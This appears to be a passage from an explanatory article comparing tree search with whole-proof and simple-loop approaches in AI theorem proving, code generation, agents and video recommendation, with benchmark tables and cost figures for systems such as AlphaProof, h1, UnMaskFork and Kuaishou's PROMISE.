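Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on school competition problems (miniF2F), past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without geometry, and undergraduate problems from the Putnam competition. Computation is the average per problem, in time on one of Google's TPU chips:

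| Method | Computation | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With extra training on each problem | 50 days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With extra training on each problem | 500 days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved another 10 to 12 percent of the problems in the two harder sets when it searched 360 times as long. For each problem still unsolved, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, and AlphaProof trained on them. It solved three problems this way at the 2024 IMO, each after two to three days. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, which brought their combined score to 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

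Even with two minutes per problem, AlphaProof did far better on the Putnam problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs and solved 5.3 percent. But AlphaProof was also trained with about 80,000 TPU days of reinforcement learning, so the difference is weak evidence that tree search itself helps. The gains from longer search are better evidence, although Hubert and colleagues used the extra computation for separate attempts as well as for larger trees.

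### Provers without a tree

A prover can also write a whole proof and have Lean check it at the end. Kripner and Straka (2026) point out in *NanoProof* that such a model has to infer on its own how each tactic changes the proof state. But an ordinary language model can write whole proofs without search software. On miniF2F, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1 percent of problems with 32 attempts per problem, and Seed-Prover, which also makes heavy use of feedback from Lean, solved 99.6 percent, matching AlphaProof's best score.

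NanoProof, an open system modelled on AlphaProof, solved 50.8 percent with 16 attempts. Its developers trained it from scratch with less than one ten-thousandth of the computation used for AlphaProof. They consider it an open question whether small models with tree search can compete with large language models given equal computation.

Reap is another open system in the style of AlphaProof. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *REAP* that their 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 79.9 percent of the 244 problems in miniF2F, compared with 76.6 percent for Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, a model of the same size that writes whole proofs. The difference is eight problems. Both systems had 32 attempts per problem, but each of Reap's attempts was an entire search with up to 8,192 simulations. Reap also had help from an 8-billion-parameter model that looks up relevant theorems in Lean's library. Two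 larger whole-proof models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored 86.1 and 84.6 percent.

Reap is fairly fast for a system that searches this much. The whole test took about three hours on 32 A100 GPUs and 800 processor cores, or about 44 GPU-seconds per search. As training progressed, its proofs needed fewer tactics because each tactic covered more of the proof, and these larger steps replaced part of the search.

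According to Wang, Ren and colleagues, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used a variant of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), while its successor, V2, writes whole proofs.

The most recent case against the tree comes from Meta. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, give an ordinary language model a simple loop to work in:

1. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean reports errors and open goals after every edit. The model can also search Lean's library and test fragments of a proof.
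2. It submits the file, or the system submits it after a fixed number of turns.
3. A separate program checks the proof against the original statement.
4. If the proof fails, a language model summarises the progress and the failed ideas, and the first model continues from the current file.

The loop stops when a proof passes or the money runs out. The model can still abandon one approach for another, but no search algorithm controls when it does.

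Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), Nexus maintains a population of incomplete proofs, which several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise, and these copies can call AlphaProof to search for proofs of individual subgoals. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each.

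These are the results on five of those problems, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model:

| System | Success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Simple version of Nexus, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full Nexus | 76% | $317 |

The simple loop did better for less than half the cost of the full system. However, the comparison covers only the five problems that all three systems solved at least once. Full Nexus also solved a sixth, Erdős problem 125, while all 16 of h1's attempts at it ended because Lean timed out. Nexus also differs from h1 in much more than its use of AlphaProof, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a step-level tree.

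A better language model can matter more than either design. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, AlphaProof solved 50. In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash matched this for an estimated 30 cents or less per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, for about $8 each. Moalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should try a strong model in a simple loop before designing a more complex system.

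A prover without tree search isn't necessarily fast. Successful attempts by h1 took up to 95 hours, longer than AlphaProof needed for its 2024 IMO problems. People trying to settle an open conjecture can wait that long.

### Programs and agents

In code generation, tests can show whether a program works, so they give tree search a more reliable score than most learned reward models do. Wei and colleagues consider tree search most effective where the final result can be checked reliably. They report typical gains of 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single answer by choosing the most likely token at each step. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, because best-of-N could use the same tests to choose among several programs.

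Tests also usually need a complete program, whereas Lean gives feedback after every tactic. A search that branches halfway through a program therefore needs rollouts to score the branches. Alternatively, every node can be a complete program, as in Sakana AI's AB-MCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search). At each node, AB-MCTS chooses whether to write a new program or refine an existing one.

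Misaki and Akiba (2026), in *UnMaskFork*, also at Sakana AI, apply tree search to masked diffusion models. These language models start with a text in which every position is blank and fill in the blanks over many passes, not necessarily from left to right. A node in UnMaskFork's tree is a partly filled text, and a branch is a choice of which model, or which settings, should continue filling it. The search works as follows:

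1. It selects a node with an upper confidence bound, as in ordinary MCTS.
2. The chosen model fills in blanks until the text reaches the next fixed level, for example from 60 to 50 percent blank.
3. The same model fills in the rest, and the search scores the finished program.
4. The search passes the score back up the tree.

The models run with almost no randomness, so the same choice at the same node always gives the same text. The search stores and reuses these texts. Once a model has completed a program, continuing any part of it requires new computation only if the search switches models. If a text has 768 positions and the search switches models when half of them are blank, it needs 384 new passes instead of 768.

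Misaki and Akiba compared the methods on three sets of programming problems, giving each 12,288 passes per problem. That is enough to write 16 complete programs. The best-of-N baseline used the same two models as AB-MCTS:

| Method | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, two models | 19% | 75% | 66% |
| AB-MCTS, two models | 21% | 81% | 68% |
| UnMaskFork | 28% | 88% | 72% |

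Both tree searches beat best-of-N on all three sets, and UnMaskFork did so by 6 to 13 points. This is one of the clearer wins for tree search at equal computation, but it may not carry over to ordinary language models. Best-of-N needs randomness to produce different samples, and Misaki and Akiba found that more randomness often worsened the output of masked diffusion models.

Methods that use the same amount of computation can also take different amounts of time. If one pass takes 0.03 seconds, UnMaskFork needs about six minutes to run its 12,288 passes one after another. Best-of-16 can write all 16 programs in parallel, so it could finish in about 23 seconds if the GPU has enough spare capacity. A programmer might accept a six-minute wait for a difficult function but not for an autocomplete suggestion.

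For agents, which act in an environment such as a website, Wei and colleagues list typical budgets of 20 to 50 rollouts, with scores that combine success and the cost of the actions. A search also has to return to earlier states. Reap can return to them exactly, because Lean can save and restore a proof state. An agent can similarly restore a copy of a code folder, but it can't take back a sent email. When an action can't be undone, the agent needs a simulation or a language model's prediction of what the action would do, and errors in that prediction can mislead the search just as a bad reward model can.

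### Three steps to a video

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses a process reward model to guide beam search in its recommendation system. The search doesn't produce written reasoning. *PROMISE* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) represents each video by three tokens, which a model generates one at a time from the user's viewing history. The first token stands for a broad group of videos, and the other two narrow it down. A wrong first token therefore sends the search to the wrong part of the catalogue, and the later tokens can't correct it.

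At each of the three steps, the search works as follows:

1. The generating model proposes continuations, and the search keeps the 4,000 most probable partial sequences.
2. The reward model scores all 4,000 in parallel.
3. The search keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and continues from those.

Training data for this reward model is easy to collect because it requires no human annotators or rollouts. Videos that users interacted with provide the correct sequences and their beginnings, and randomly chosen other videos provide the wrong ones.

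Guo and colleagues tested what happens when the reward model scores only some of the steps. The measure is the share of videos users really interacted with that the search found among its final 1,000:

| Steps that the reward model scores | Videos found |
|---|---|
| None | 22.96% |
| Last step only | 26.50% |
| Last two steps | 31.99% |
| All three steps | 33.58% |

Scoring only the last step, which is similar to choosing among finished answers, added 3.5 points. Scoring the earlier steps as well added another 7.1 points, so most of the gain came from guiding the search before it was finished. Few experiments on mathematical reasoning separate these two effects so clearly.

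The company then ran a seven-day test in two of its apps. In each app, about 20 million users got recommendations from guided search, and as many got them from a generative model with ordinary beam search. Guided search increased total time spent by 0.12 percent in one app and 0.13 percent in the other. Both increases were statistically significant, and even small percentages matter to a company of this size, though time spent watching is an imperfect measure of recommendation quality.

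Kuaishou later deployed the version with 4,000 candidates, which has 15 percent more parameters and 10 percent higher latency than the system without the reward model.

The increase is small for several reasons. The reward model is a single block that reuses what the main model has already computed about the user, and Guo and colleagues sped up the selection of the top candidates. The search has only three rounds, and every step is exactly one token long, so no candidate has to wait for a slower one. A mathematics search with steps of 50 to 200 tokens lacks these advantages, except possibly a small reward model.

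### Parallel reasoning in commercial models

At least one commercial system, Harmonic's prover Aristotle, combines a language model with a documented tree search. Harmonic offers it through a public interface. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle as a proof-search model with MCTS and a pipeline for informal reasoning. The pipeline proposes intermediate results, and the search completes the formal proofs in Lean. Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems.

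General-purpose models reached the same level that year. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. Google's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, 35 of 42 points, with official certification. The scores don't show whether either model searched a tree of reasoning steps.

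Some commercial models, including Deep Think, can work on several lines of reasoning at once, but that doesn't require a tree either. Majority voting also uses parallel reasoning, as do agents that work separately and exchange results. OpenAI used such agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Moalla and colleagues, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours.
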